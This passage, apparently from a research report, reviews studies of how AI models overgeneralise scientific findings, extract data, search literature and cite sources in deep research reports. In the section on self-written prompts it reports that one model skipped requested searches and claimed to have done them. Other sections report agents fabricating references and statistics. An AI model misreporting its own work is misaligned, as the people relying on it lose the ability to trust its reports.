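The researchers accept that the experts are a demanding standard, because they were doctors writing for other doctors. A university press office might have done worse. Utrecht University's announcement of the study, for example, opens by stating that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study checked only whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were accurate.

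### Whether a broader sentence misleads anyone

The psychologist Matt Grawitch thinks the study measures the wrong thing. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that people read summaries to find out what a study means, which requires some generalising. Grawitch also argues that abstracts are the most cautious and compressed part of a paper, so almost any interpretation of one will look like an error, and that researchers go much further in their own discussion sections. On this view, the study can't show which of the models' departures from the wording of abstracts are unreasonable.

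Part of this is clearly right, and Peters and Chin-Yee agree that some broad claims are justified and useful. For example, a summary of the evidence on smoking should not be limited to the people in the studies. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get what the text claims.

The idea that abstracts are unusually cautious is more doubtful. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used one of OpenAI's open models to rate how strongly papers state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. These ratings came from a model, and they measure how strongly a claim is stated, not how broadly it applies. But if Thelwall is right, a model that sees only the abstract can exaggerate a paper's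 findings even when it repeats the abstract word for word.

The argument about generic sentences depends on how people read them. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study in which 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and medicine, read 18 one-sentence findings from those two fields. Each finding came in three versions. For example, people might see that statins reduce the risk of major heart problems, that statins reduced it, or that the study suggests they reduce it. Participants rated how credible the finding was and how widely it applied, the latter on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

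Psychologists rated the generic versions about a third of a point narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about half a point narrower. Experts from other fields rated them about the same as laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek half a point broader. Both models also rated the findings as more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a full point.

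A generic sentence need not mislead a specialist, who will mentally add the missing limits, but a lay reader is likely to take it more broadly. That is a reasonable answer to Grawitch, since the people who most need a summary are usually not specialists in the subject. But it is incomplete, because the study has no correct answers and the experts may have been too strict. The finding about statins does apply to a great many people, and DeepSeek often defended its high ratings by pointing to other research that agreed.

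The results raise more doubt about the advice to use the past tense. Laypeople also interpreted the past-tense versions much more broadly than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense may protect lay readers less than people assume. The 2025 scores depend so heavily on tense that a developer could lower them by training a model to write "was effective", but many readers would come away with the same impression. Stating who was studied and how long the study lasted would probably help more.

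When asked which wording was best for reporting a result, 64% of the human participants who chose one preferred "this study suggests that" and 6% preferred the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often explaining that it would be easier for non-experts to understand. DeepSeek never or hardly ever chose the generic, and mostly agreed with the humans. A model's survey answers aren't a reliable guide to how it writes, but these answers fit the earlier summaries.

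### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the 2025 study exactly on current models. Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on the study's own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. The test covered only one paper and two models, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest systematic test in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, though they looked at certainty instead of breadth, such as whether a model turns "may cause" into "causes". They gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked them to paraphrase each one or rewrite it as *The New York Times* might report it. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each new sentence with the original, without being told which was which, and judged whether one was more certain. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction.

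| Model | Paraphrase | News version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 (a small version) | 60.2% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In the news versions, Claude and Gemini tended to write that researchers had "discovered" something and to drop the original's hedges, while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases like "we find". LLaMA 3.3, the only model in both studies, did worst at paraphrasing here and at summarising in 2025.

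These are high rates for a task as simple as rewording one sentence, but they count slight changes, and people often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. Agreement among the 129 people who checked a sample was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The judging model matched their average opinion better than a typical participant did. All five models are small or fairly old, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

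Small changes can also accumulate when a text is reworded repeatedly. When Belem and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty of 20% of them in the first round. After five rounds, each starting from the previous paraphrase, the share was 40%. Something similar could happen when a model summarises a press release that another model wrote from an abstract.

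Belem and colleagues' results conflict with two pieces of advice from 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the lowest temperature, at which the model always chooses the likeliest word, consistently worsened the distortion of certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that asking for accuracy increased overgeneralising, whereas Belem and colleagues found that prompts could reduce the distortion, though not eliminate it. The two teams measured different things with different prompts, so both could be right, but neither using a low temperature nor avoiding requests for accuracy looks like a safe general rule.

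Larger 2026 models still wrote worse summaries than people did in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). The study compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five collections of texts, one of them scientific papers rewritten for the public. Readers who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT and Claude scored slightly higher than people for coherence, so a model's summary may read better than a human one while containing less information.

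These figures pool all five collections. In the scientific collection, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims only against the source paper, but came out ahead again when they also checked against outside knowledge. The human writers had added background that was true but not in the paper, which a strict comparison with the source would count as an error. Grawitch makes much the same complaint about the 2025 study.

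On narrower medical tasks, models have matched experts. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) compared summaries of a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation. The sample was small, and the researchers warn that finding no difference doesn't show that the summaries were equally good. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested how well GPT-5 models extract structured evidence from single biomedical papers. The models were indistinguishable from experts at this, but weaker at criticising methods and noticing contradictions. It is harder to omit the dose or the population when filling in a form that asks for them than when writing a paragraph. Some of the newest models still overstate findings when they combine many sources, as Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett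 (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*.

### What a summary leaves out

Most broadened claims start when a summary leaves out details. In one example from the 2025 study, the original conclusion was that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It included the two weekly doses tested, the length of the trial (26 weeks), the patients' other treatments and the drug's lack of effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in young people with the disease. The summary left out the comparison with a placebo and all of those details, and added the word "safe".

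A summary has to drop something, so the difficulty is knowing how much it can lose. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, an essay in the journal *eLife*, argue that shortening a text makes it more useful up to a point and then suddenly makes it useless. (The title refers to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives the answer 42 when nobody remembers the question.) They write the value of a summary of length *L* as

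$$V(L) = \frac{R(L) \cdot U(L)}{C(L)}$$

*R* is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct from the summary, *C* is the effort of reading the summary, and *U* is whether the reader can act on it. *U* stays close to 1 as long as the summary includes the conditions under which the finding holds, and drops towards zero if it omits them.

Made-up numbers show why *U* matters. Let the formula's denominator be the number of words. A 200-word summary of the drug X trial that conveys 80% of the paper has a value of 0.8/200 = 0.004, and a 50-word summary that conveys half of it scores 0.01. "Drug X helps older adults with insomnia sleep better" is nine words long, and if it conveys 20%, it scores 0.022 and looks best. But if a doctor can't safely act on it, so that *U* is 0.05, its value falls to about 0.001. Spitale and Germani have not measured any of these quantities, so the formula states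 their argument but isn't evidence for it.

How much a summary can leave out and still be useful depends on the reader. The nine words are enough for someone deciding whether a paper belongs in a review of insomnia drugs, but not for someone writing a treatment guideline. Spitale and Germani worry most about a summary that is made for the first kind of use and later put to the second. For example, a researcher makes a one-line note to sort papers, saves it, and a year later copies it into a grant proposal. The note was fine for sorting, so checking it against the paper at the time would have found nothing wrong, and a better model wouldn't have helped.

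They call this a prediction, since nobody has yet followed a machine-written summary from one use to the next. But a 2009 study of the citations around a single biomedical claim found a human precedent. Researchers had repeated the claim without its conditions and turned hypotheses into facts just by citing them. These distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

They also raise the objection that the alternative to a machine's summary is often reading nothing, and that a rough idea of a hundred papers may well be worth more than a precise knowledge of three. They answer that this holds for tasks such as sorting papers but not for reporting findings, because the conditions are part of what was found. That seems right for the dulaglutide example, because a doctor who has read nothing about the drug at least knows to look up the dose.

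Their proposal is that AI tools should report how much a summary has removed and how easily a reader can get it back. They suggest three measures:

- the share of the summary's claims that link to a source (they call this "coverage")
- how much effort it takes to get from a claim to the passage behind it ("depth")
- whether that passage really supports the claim ("warrant")

A link to the exact paragraph would score well on depth, while a link to a forty-page report would score badly. For a single paper supplied by the user, this resembles Illingworth's advice to ask for the exact sentence behind each claim, except that the tool would do it automatically and publish a score.

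These measures would make broadened claims much easier to catch. Anyone who clicked through from "effective and safe" to the original conclusion would see the doses and the 26 weeks. But all three start from the claims in the summary, so they don't measure how much it leaves out. A summary that left out a serious side effect could link every remaining sentence to the right passage and get a perfect score. To catch that, a tool would have to list the population, dose, duration, comparison and side effects that the paper reports, and mark which of them the summary kept.

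## One literature review with less and less human help

A model's mistakes are easier to spot in a table than in a paragraph, because a reader can check each cell. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, had models rebuild a table of heart muscle measurements that researchers had compiled by hand for a 2006 paper. They gave the models less help each time. First, they supplied the source papers and a prompt written by an expert. Next, the models had to write their own prompts. Finally, deep research agents (systems that search, read and write a long cited report) had to find the papers as well.

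### What the table measured

Heart muscle contracts when calcium binds to a protein called troponin C, and relaxes when the calcium comes off again. Niederer, Hunter and Smith built a computer model of this for *A quantitative analysis of cardiac myocyte relaxation* (2006), so they needed to know how tightly the calcium binds. They took measurements from 19 papers, some of them from the 1980s, which gave 40 entries. (Steven Niederer worked on the 2026 study too.)

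The usual measure of tightness is the dissociation constant, $K_d$, which is the calcium concentration that fills half of the binding sites. A low $K_d$ means tight binding. In the simplest case,

$$\text{share of sites filled} = \frac{[\mathrm{Ca}]}{[\mathrm{Ca}] + K_d}$$

where [Ca] is the concentration of free calcium. Some papers report the association constant instead, which is $1/K_d$, and the table has a column for each.

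Neither number is much use without the conditions of the experiment. Rayani, Seffernick and colleagues (2021), in *Binding of calcium and magnesium to human cardiac troponin C*, measured a $K_d$ of 15.2 micromolar for part of the human protein. When they added magnesium, which competes with calcium for the same site, the $K_d$ rose to 48.9 micromolar. Free calcium reaches about 1 micromolar during a heartbeat, at which the formula gives 6% of sites filled without magnesium and 2% with it. So someone who copied the right number but missed the magnesium could be off by a factor of three. Rayani and colleagues also warn that temperature can change the results by orders of magnitude, and that purified troponin C may behave very differently from troponin C inside a muscle fibre.

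Each entry therefore has seven fields: the two constants, the species, the temperature, the magnesium concentration, the measurement method, and the form of troponin used.

### With the papers and an expert's prompt

Romanov and colleagues could obtain 18 of the 19 papers, which contain 39 of the 40 entries. They used seven models through their ordinary web pages, as most people do, and gave each model one paper at a time along with the expert's prompt. They did this five times. In the last column of the table, a field counts as correct if the model got it right in at least three of the five runs.

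| Model | Average of five runs | Worst run | Best run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 89.4% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7% | 80.2% | 93.4% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87.8% | 79.9% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 85.6% | 75.5% | 93.0% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.5% | 78.4% | 95.2% | 89.0% |

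A single run can be very misleading. Anyone who tried Kimi once would probably have seen about 80% accuracy, but one run in five reached 95%, nearly as high as GPT-5.5's score. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and accuracy was rising fast. DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2.

The models were much better at copying numbers than at working out what the numbers described. They got the two binding constants right in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the form of troponin in only 80.7%. The figures for the constants slightly overstate the models' accuracy. They presumably cover only the entries the models found, because the seven models averaged about 95% on the constants when missed entries counted as wrong. The researchers also used the constants to match each model's rows to the rows of the table, so a row with a badly wrong constant might have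 gone unmatched.

The accuracy scores also don't reflect surplus rows. GPT-5.5 returned 2.7 surplus rows for every entry in the table, or roughly 105 in all, and Kimi returned 3.6 per entry. These rows contained real data from the papers but didn't answer the question, so a researcher would have to go through them to find the rows that did.

The models' answers also revealed mistakes in the human table. When nearly all the models differed from it in the same place, Romanov and colleagues went back to the papers. They found a wrong conversion factor between the two constants, a temperature listed as 25°C that should have been "room temperature", and magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong measurements. They corrected the table before scoring the models against it. That seems fair, though this method can't catch mistakes that the models share with the table.

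Three papers, two from 1987 and one from 1997, caused the most trouble. On one, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi 94.3%; on another, Gemini scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 100%. These papers describe measurements on muscle fibres at several magnesium concentrations, and some give the same constant measured by two methods, or one value in the text and a conflicting one in a table. Two of the papers in the collection existed only as scanned images, and the software that converted them to text garbled the exponents, which matters because misreading $10^5$ as $10^6$ makes a constant ten times too large. Papers from the 1980s also use older terms, and Opus, which tends to follow instructions literally, had trouble when the prompt didn't mention them.

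*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* found a similar difference in clinical studies. GPT-4o extracted 81.6% of background facts without error but only 64.4% of outcomes. Outcomes are numbers too, so numbers aren't always easy to extract. The hard part is probably matching each number to the right group, time and method.

Judging what a paper is about can be harder still. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools the 102 articles behind a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents designed for programming, copied every supporting quotation word for word. Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations. All three correctly identified the 18 articles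 that discuss the plume at length, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the other 84 in that group, although those articles mention it only in passing. A review based on those labels would make the subject look much better studied than it is.

The same tools then each wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which synthesis, both rated every one higher for truthfulness than for insight. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it had many rules against unsupported statements and no reward for good interpretation. It also forbade the tools to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus".

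### With prompts the models wrote

Writing an expert prompt takes time and knowledge of the subject. Romanov and colleagues next told the models only what data they wanted and how to lay out the table. Each model had to look up prompting advice and the field's terms, write three prompts, and combine them into one. The researchers then tested the combined prompts on eight of the papers, five times each.

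GPT-5.5 got 90.3% of the fields right with its own prompt, compared with 95.6% on the same papers with the expert's prompt. Opus 4.8 scored 85.5%, down 4.8 points. The other five models scored between 57.8% and 74.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the most, by 32.5 points, which the researchers blame on its failure to do the searches. It kept skipping them even when the researchers asked again, and typically reported that it had done them.

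Accuracy fell most for the method of measurement, by an average of 27.5 points. The expert's prompt had explained how to interpret the methods, and the models' prompts were less explicit. Accuracy for the form of troponin, already the hardest field, fell by only 2.1 points.

A prompt that resembled the expert's didn't necessarily work better. The researchers scored each prompt on 38 features of the expert's version, and DeepSeek's came second, but DeepSeek was fifth in accuracy. Across the seven models, the correlation between prompt score and accuracy was weak (0.36) and could easily be due to chance. Each model used only its own prompt, so this comparison can't separate the quality of a prompt from the ability of the model. Having GPT-5.5 work from DeepSeek's prompt would have been a better test.

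### When agents had to find the papers

In the last version of the task, seven deep research agents had to find up to 20 papers published before 2005 and extract the same data from them. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 53.7% of the 19 papers in an average run. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, an agent built to search scientific literature, found 29.5%. Opus's results also varied more, from 7 papers in its worst run to 14 in its best, while GPT-5.5 found 7 or 8 nearly every time.

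Five of the seven agents, including Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, invented no references. But GLM-5.2 fabricated 29% of its references and Qwen3.7-Plus 45%, which is close to the rates for models that answer from memory. Only 2 of Qwen's 60 references were free of errors. So a search tool doesn't guarantee real references, but for the better agents the main problem is now coverage, the share of the relevant papers they find.

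Opus cited about 20 papers per run, of which about ten were in the 2006 table. The other ten were not necessarily mistakes, because a human list of references is an imperfect standard. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, had a model judge the references in 250 computer science papers and found that only 51% were at least moderately relevant to the paper's topic. For lists of the same length from the best automated systems, the figure was 86% to 88%. Many of the human references credited software or standard methods, which is a good reason to cite a paper. The model had only the abstract of each cited paper, so it could also have missed a connection.

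This objection is weaker for the heart-muscle table. Each of its 19 papers supplied a measurement that the 2006 model used, so an agent that missed a paper also missed data. The objection still applies to the ten extra papers, which shouldn't count against Opus until someone checks them, because the 2006 team may have overlooked some useful papers.

Sahu and colleagues also show how much effort good coverage can take. Their system reads the paper in question, searches on keywords, and then follows the references in the papers it finds. It raised coverage from below 20% to above 80%, but only by collecting about 10,000 candidates per paper. Nobody would read that many, so the ranking matters as much as the search. The top 1,000 candidates included about half of the references, and the top 20 included about a tenth.

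### How much of the loss comes from missed papers

Opus 4.8 recovered 39.9% of the fields in the table, GPT-5.5 37.1% and Edison 34.6%. These scores are far below the about 90% that the best models managed when they were given the papers. An agent can't extract data from a paper it hasn't found, so missed papers must explain part of the drop.

Missed papers may explain less than half of the fields that Opus missed. Opus missed 46% of the papers and 60% of the fields, but the first figure is an average over five runs and the second pools all five. If the two were comparable, missed papers would explain most of the missed fields, and Opus would have got about three-quarters of the fields right in the papers it found. But if pooling means that a field counts when any run got it right, the fair comparison is with the papers that Opus found at least once. Its best run alone found 74% of them,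 so missed papers would explain at most 26 of the 60 lost percentage points, and Opus would have got at most 54% of the fields right in the papers it found.

Edison's results point towards this second reading. Edison recovered 34.6% of the fields but found 29.5% of the papers per run. If both figures described a typical run, that would be odd unless the papers it found had more than their share of the 40 entries.

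On either reading, Opus scored lower on the papers it found than the 85.5% it got with supplied papers and its own prompt. The agents may have had only the abstracts of some papers, and abstracts seldom give the magnesium concentration. They may also have taken values from later papers that quoted the originals. Among the constants the agents did report for the entries, 89% of those for association and 84% of those for dissociation were within a factor of two, which is a loose standard for a quantity that changes threefold with a little magnesium. Running the same agents with the 18 papers attached would show how much of the loss comes from the search, but Romanov and colleagues didn't do this.

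### Paywalls, blocked software and scanned pages

Romanov and colleagues suggest that limited access may account for some of the missing papers. Of the real papers that the agents cited, 63% were free to read. For Edison, the share was 91%. These figures cover only cited papers, so they are weak evidence about the papers the agents missed. They do show that an agent can cite a paper without being able to read it in full.

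Paywalls matter more in some fields than in others. According to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), roughly half of newly published papers are open to everyone. The share is above 80% in astronomy and tropical medicine but below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. An agent limited to open papers could therefore review one subject quite well but miss nearly all the new papers in another.

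Al Kalbani and colleagues asked Codex and Claude Code to find every article that contains the phrase "Spanish plume", once on the open web and once after logging in through the University of Manchester's library. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles on the open web and 82 with the library login, while Claude Code found 15 and 79. Claude Code was running Claude Opus 5, which found only 7 articles through Claude's ordinary web interface. Coverage in this test depended more on what a tool could open than on which model it used.

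The gain is probably larger than it would be for most searches. Most of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing, so a tool usually needs the full text to find the phrase. One subscription database, which indexes only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar returned 183. Someone looking for the main papers on a subject depends less on full text. But without controlled access to a library, no tool found more than 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length.

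A subscription doesn't remove every obstacle. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked automated requests from Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. Codex could access the site and found 8. The journal *Weather*, which published about a third of the collection, offers its articles from before about 2005 online only as scanned images, so a search can't match words inside them. After the login, Claude Code found 93% of the articles published since 2020 but only 39% of those from before 2000. Codex did about equally well on both.

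Many of the papers behind the heart-muscle table date from the same period and may be equally hard to search. People also face some of the same kinds of barrier, since even researchers at Imperial College London and Cambridge could get only 18 of the 19. But a person who finds a title in an old bibliography can ask a library for a copy. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that paywalls used to slow research down, but now remove papers altogether from the research that agents do.

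### Older searches, and a review that began with a list

Finding half of the papers is good compared with earlier tools. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared models with people at the tasks in a systematic review, which tries to find and assess every study on a question. In searches, the models missed 68% to 96% of the studies that people had found, with a median of 91%. They made errors in 4% to 31% of the data they extracted. Clark and colleagues advised researchers not to use these tools for searching, and to use them for the other tasks only with human oversight.

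The search figures come from only three studies, all of tools released in 2024 or earlier. Opus 4.8 missed 46% of the papers in the heart-muscle table and GPT-5.5 missed 61%, both better than the best result in that review. Edison missed about 70%, which would fall within the review's range. The topics and methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, an agent that misses half of the studies can't produce a systematic review by itself, so the advice about searching holds for now, at least for agents without library access.

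*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduced a system called otto-SR and reported much more favourable results. In a test on 32,357 citations, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in a review, while human researchers kept 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. Otto-SR also extracted 93.1% of the data correctly, compared with 79.7% for the humans.

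Then the team used otto-SR to redo and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its careful reviews of medical evidence. A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the system found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had 64. Some of the 114 may be newer than the original reviews. After two people had checked the differences, the results of two reviews became statistically significant with the new data, and those of another were no longer significant.

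This contradicts Clark and colleagues less than it seems to. According to otto-SR's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the process begins when a user uploads a list of citations. Somebody has already searched the databases, and the system sorts the results and reads them. Its models, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, are also older and weaker than the ones that found half or less of the heart-muscle papers. So if a librarian runs the search and a model sorts the results, the review may well be better than one done entirely by hand.

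### Agreement as a warning sign

A researcher who hands over the reading to a model needs a way to tell which answers to check. Romanov and colleagues tested whether disagreement between repeated runs could identify them, using a separate task about brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Seven models judged whether each of ten papers met 23 reporting guidelines, such as how many organoids the experimenters should sample. Each model made each yes-or-no judgment five times. Two reviewers with PhD-level training each did the same task once.

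The two reviewers disagreed with each other on 20.9% of the judgements, about as often as the models disagreed with them. Where the reviewers agreed, a model's answer matched theirs 93.2% of the time if all five runs gave that answer, 65.0% if four did, and 55.2% if only three did. For a yes-or-no question, 55.2% is hardly better than chance. Even one run that gives a different answer is a good reason to check the paper itself.

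Unanimous answers need some checking too, because there are so many of them. Opus 4.7 was unanimous on 87% of its judgements. If 6.8% of those were wrong, and the remaining 13% split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, about half of its errors would be in unanimous answers. Similarly, in the heart-muscle test, about 5% of the fields that a model got consistently right or consistently wrong with the expert's prompt were consistently wrong.

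Asking different models helps more than asking the same one again. Five runs of one model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, while a vote among three different models matched them 92.1% of the time and a vote among five matched them 93.3% of the time. A model that misreads a guideline will probably misread it the same way on the next run, but another model may not. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites an earlier study of two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. When the two agreed, the data they extracted were 94% accurate, compared with about 80% for one model alone.

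Different models can still share a mistake. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT-5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, had two models extract 384 pieces of data from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children. Both models were fully correct on 315 (82%), both wrong on 15 and both incomplete on 28. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct on 95.1%, but the detailed results add up to 339, or 88.3%. Most errors were small omissions in complicated fields such as surgical technique, where two models could easily leave out the same thing.

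Answers can also agree when the question is a poor one. One of the ten organoid papers was a concept paper, which proposes a method, so guidelines for ordinary experiments may not suit it. Only Opus 4.7 pointed this out, and the other models filled in the answers as usual.

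## Where errors enter a deep research report

In the heart-muscle test, Claude Opus got fewer values right from papers it found itself than from papers the researchers gave it, but the results couldn't show where it went wrong. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three deep research systems to find where errors began: AI-Q from the chip company Nvidia, MS-Agent from the developer ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026, these were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test of long reports with citations. Because the systems' code is public, the team could record what each part of a system received and wrote.

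### From web page to report

All three systems split the work among several components, most of which are language models with their own instructions. A search engine finds web pages, and a searcher shortens them by copying excerpts or writing summaries. A researcher reads this material and writes notes with citations. An orchestrator assigns the research, collects the notes and produces the final report. It works mainly from the notes, so it can cite pages it has not read.

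AI-Q also has a planner that prepares an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts chapters for the orchestrator to edit. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and a much smaller open model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as its researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano for searching, GPT-5 mini for notes and chapters, and GPT-5 as the orchestrator. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout. All these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer systems may make fewer mistakes.

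### How the test classifies a sentence

The usual measure of citation support is the share of sentences in a finished report that have a supporting citation, among those that need one. This shows how often support is missing, but not which component was responsible. Hirsch and colleagues compared each sentence a component wrote with the material that component had received. They assumed this material was correct, so a researcher component passes the test even if it accurately repeats something the searcher component made up.

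A judging model, GPT-5 mini, first sets aside sentences that need no citation, such as transitions. For each of the others, it picks out the passages in the input that support the sentence, then checks for four kinds of error in this order:

- *Hallucination*: the input doesn't fully support the sentence, even if only one detail is missing.
- *Reliance on uncited input*: the input supports the sentence, but some of the necessary support comes from a passage that has no citation.
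- *Uncited output*: the supporting passages have citations, but the sentence has none. For example, AI-Q's researcher linked a note about Berkshire Hathaway's holdings to the company's 1992 shareholder letter, and the orchestrator used the note but dropped the link.
- *Insufficient citations*: the sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs. AI-Q's researcher wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. It cited a press release that gives the billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents.

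Each sentence gets only the first label that applies. The last three labels are all for sentences that agree with the input, so many of the mistakes Hirsch and colleagues counted are missing citations rather than false statements.

A hallucination in this sense can still be true. In a sentence about how much Japanese consumers would pay for safer food, AI-Q's orchestrator included points that its notes didn't support. Some of those points were in the cited article, and the model may have included them because of what it had learned about the subject in training.

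### Mistakes by component

The researchers ran the systems on 20 questions in English and sampled up to ten sentences per component for each question. The table gives the share of sampled items with a mistake. For copied excerpts, a mistake means the excerpt lost context it needed.

| What the component wrote | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
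| Summaries of one page | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | | |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | | |
| Reporter's chapters | | 61.6% | |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summaries of a single page were fairly reliable, but AI-Q's summaries of several pages were wrong 62.0% of the time. The search service Tavily writes these summaries from the top three results for each query. Tavily may use a weaker model than the other systems do, so this doesn't prove that combining pages causes the errors.

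The other two systems give better evidence. In TrajectoryKit, the same model made mistakes in 14.9% of sentences when it summarised one page and in 50.0% when it wrote notes from several sources. In MS-Agent, the stronger GPT-5 mini did far worse on notes than the weaker GPT-5 nano did on single pages. Lost links don't explain this, because 92% of the mistakes in MS-Agent's notes were hallucinations. (MS-Agent copies very short pages instead of summarising them, which may flatter its 0.9% a little.)

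The orchestrators in AI-Q and MS-Agent made fewer and less serious mistakes than the researchers. Hallucinations were 79% of the AI-Q researcher's mistakes but only 31% of its orchestrator's. None of the sampled mistakes by MS-Agent's orchestrator were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues think the orchestrators did better because they run on better models. TrajectoryKit, which doesn't switch to a better model at the end, hallucinated at every stage. The team didn't test this explanation by swapping models within one system.

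### What reaches the reader

In the finished reports, the cited sources supported 58.7% of AI-Q's sentences that needed a citation, 28.5% of MS-Agent's and 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's. Hirsch and colleagues traced each unsupported sentence back from the report, component by component, until they found a mistake. In AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researcher and 0.4% to the searcher. MS-Agent's errors were split almost evenly between the orchestrator and the reporter. All of TrajectoryKit's errors came from the orchestrator.

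The tracing method attributes 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, though the researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never get into the report. Another is that the method works backward from the report and stops at the first mistake found. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator repeats it without its link, the method records only a missing citation by the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake, whether or not an earlier component also made one.

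In AI-Q's reports, 41.3% of the sentences lacked support. About 31% of these errors were hallucinations, meaning that the sentence contained something the writer's input didn't support, and the rest were citation problems. So roughly 13 in every 100 sentences contained a hallucination, and another 28 had only a citation problem. About 11% of MS-Agent's errors were hallucinations, which works out to 8 in every 100 sentences. So MS-Agent's citations were much worse than AI-Q's, but it may have invented less. One reason for MS-Agent's low score is that its reports sometimes cite the code numbers of internal notes, which are useless to a reader.

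For TrajectoryKit the figure is nearly 90 in 100. It often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source, yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) also found that systems can leave out key evidence and attribute claims to the wrong source without lowering their quality scores. A high quality ranking is therefore weak evidence that a report is accurate.

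### Following a claim through AI-Q

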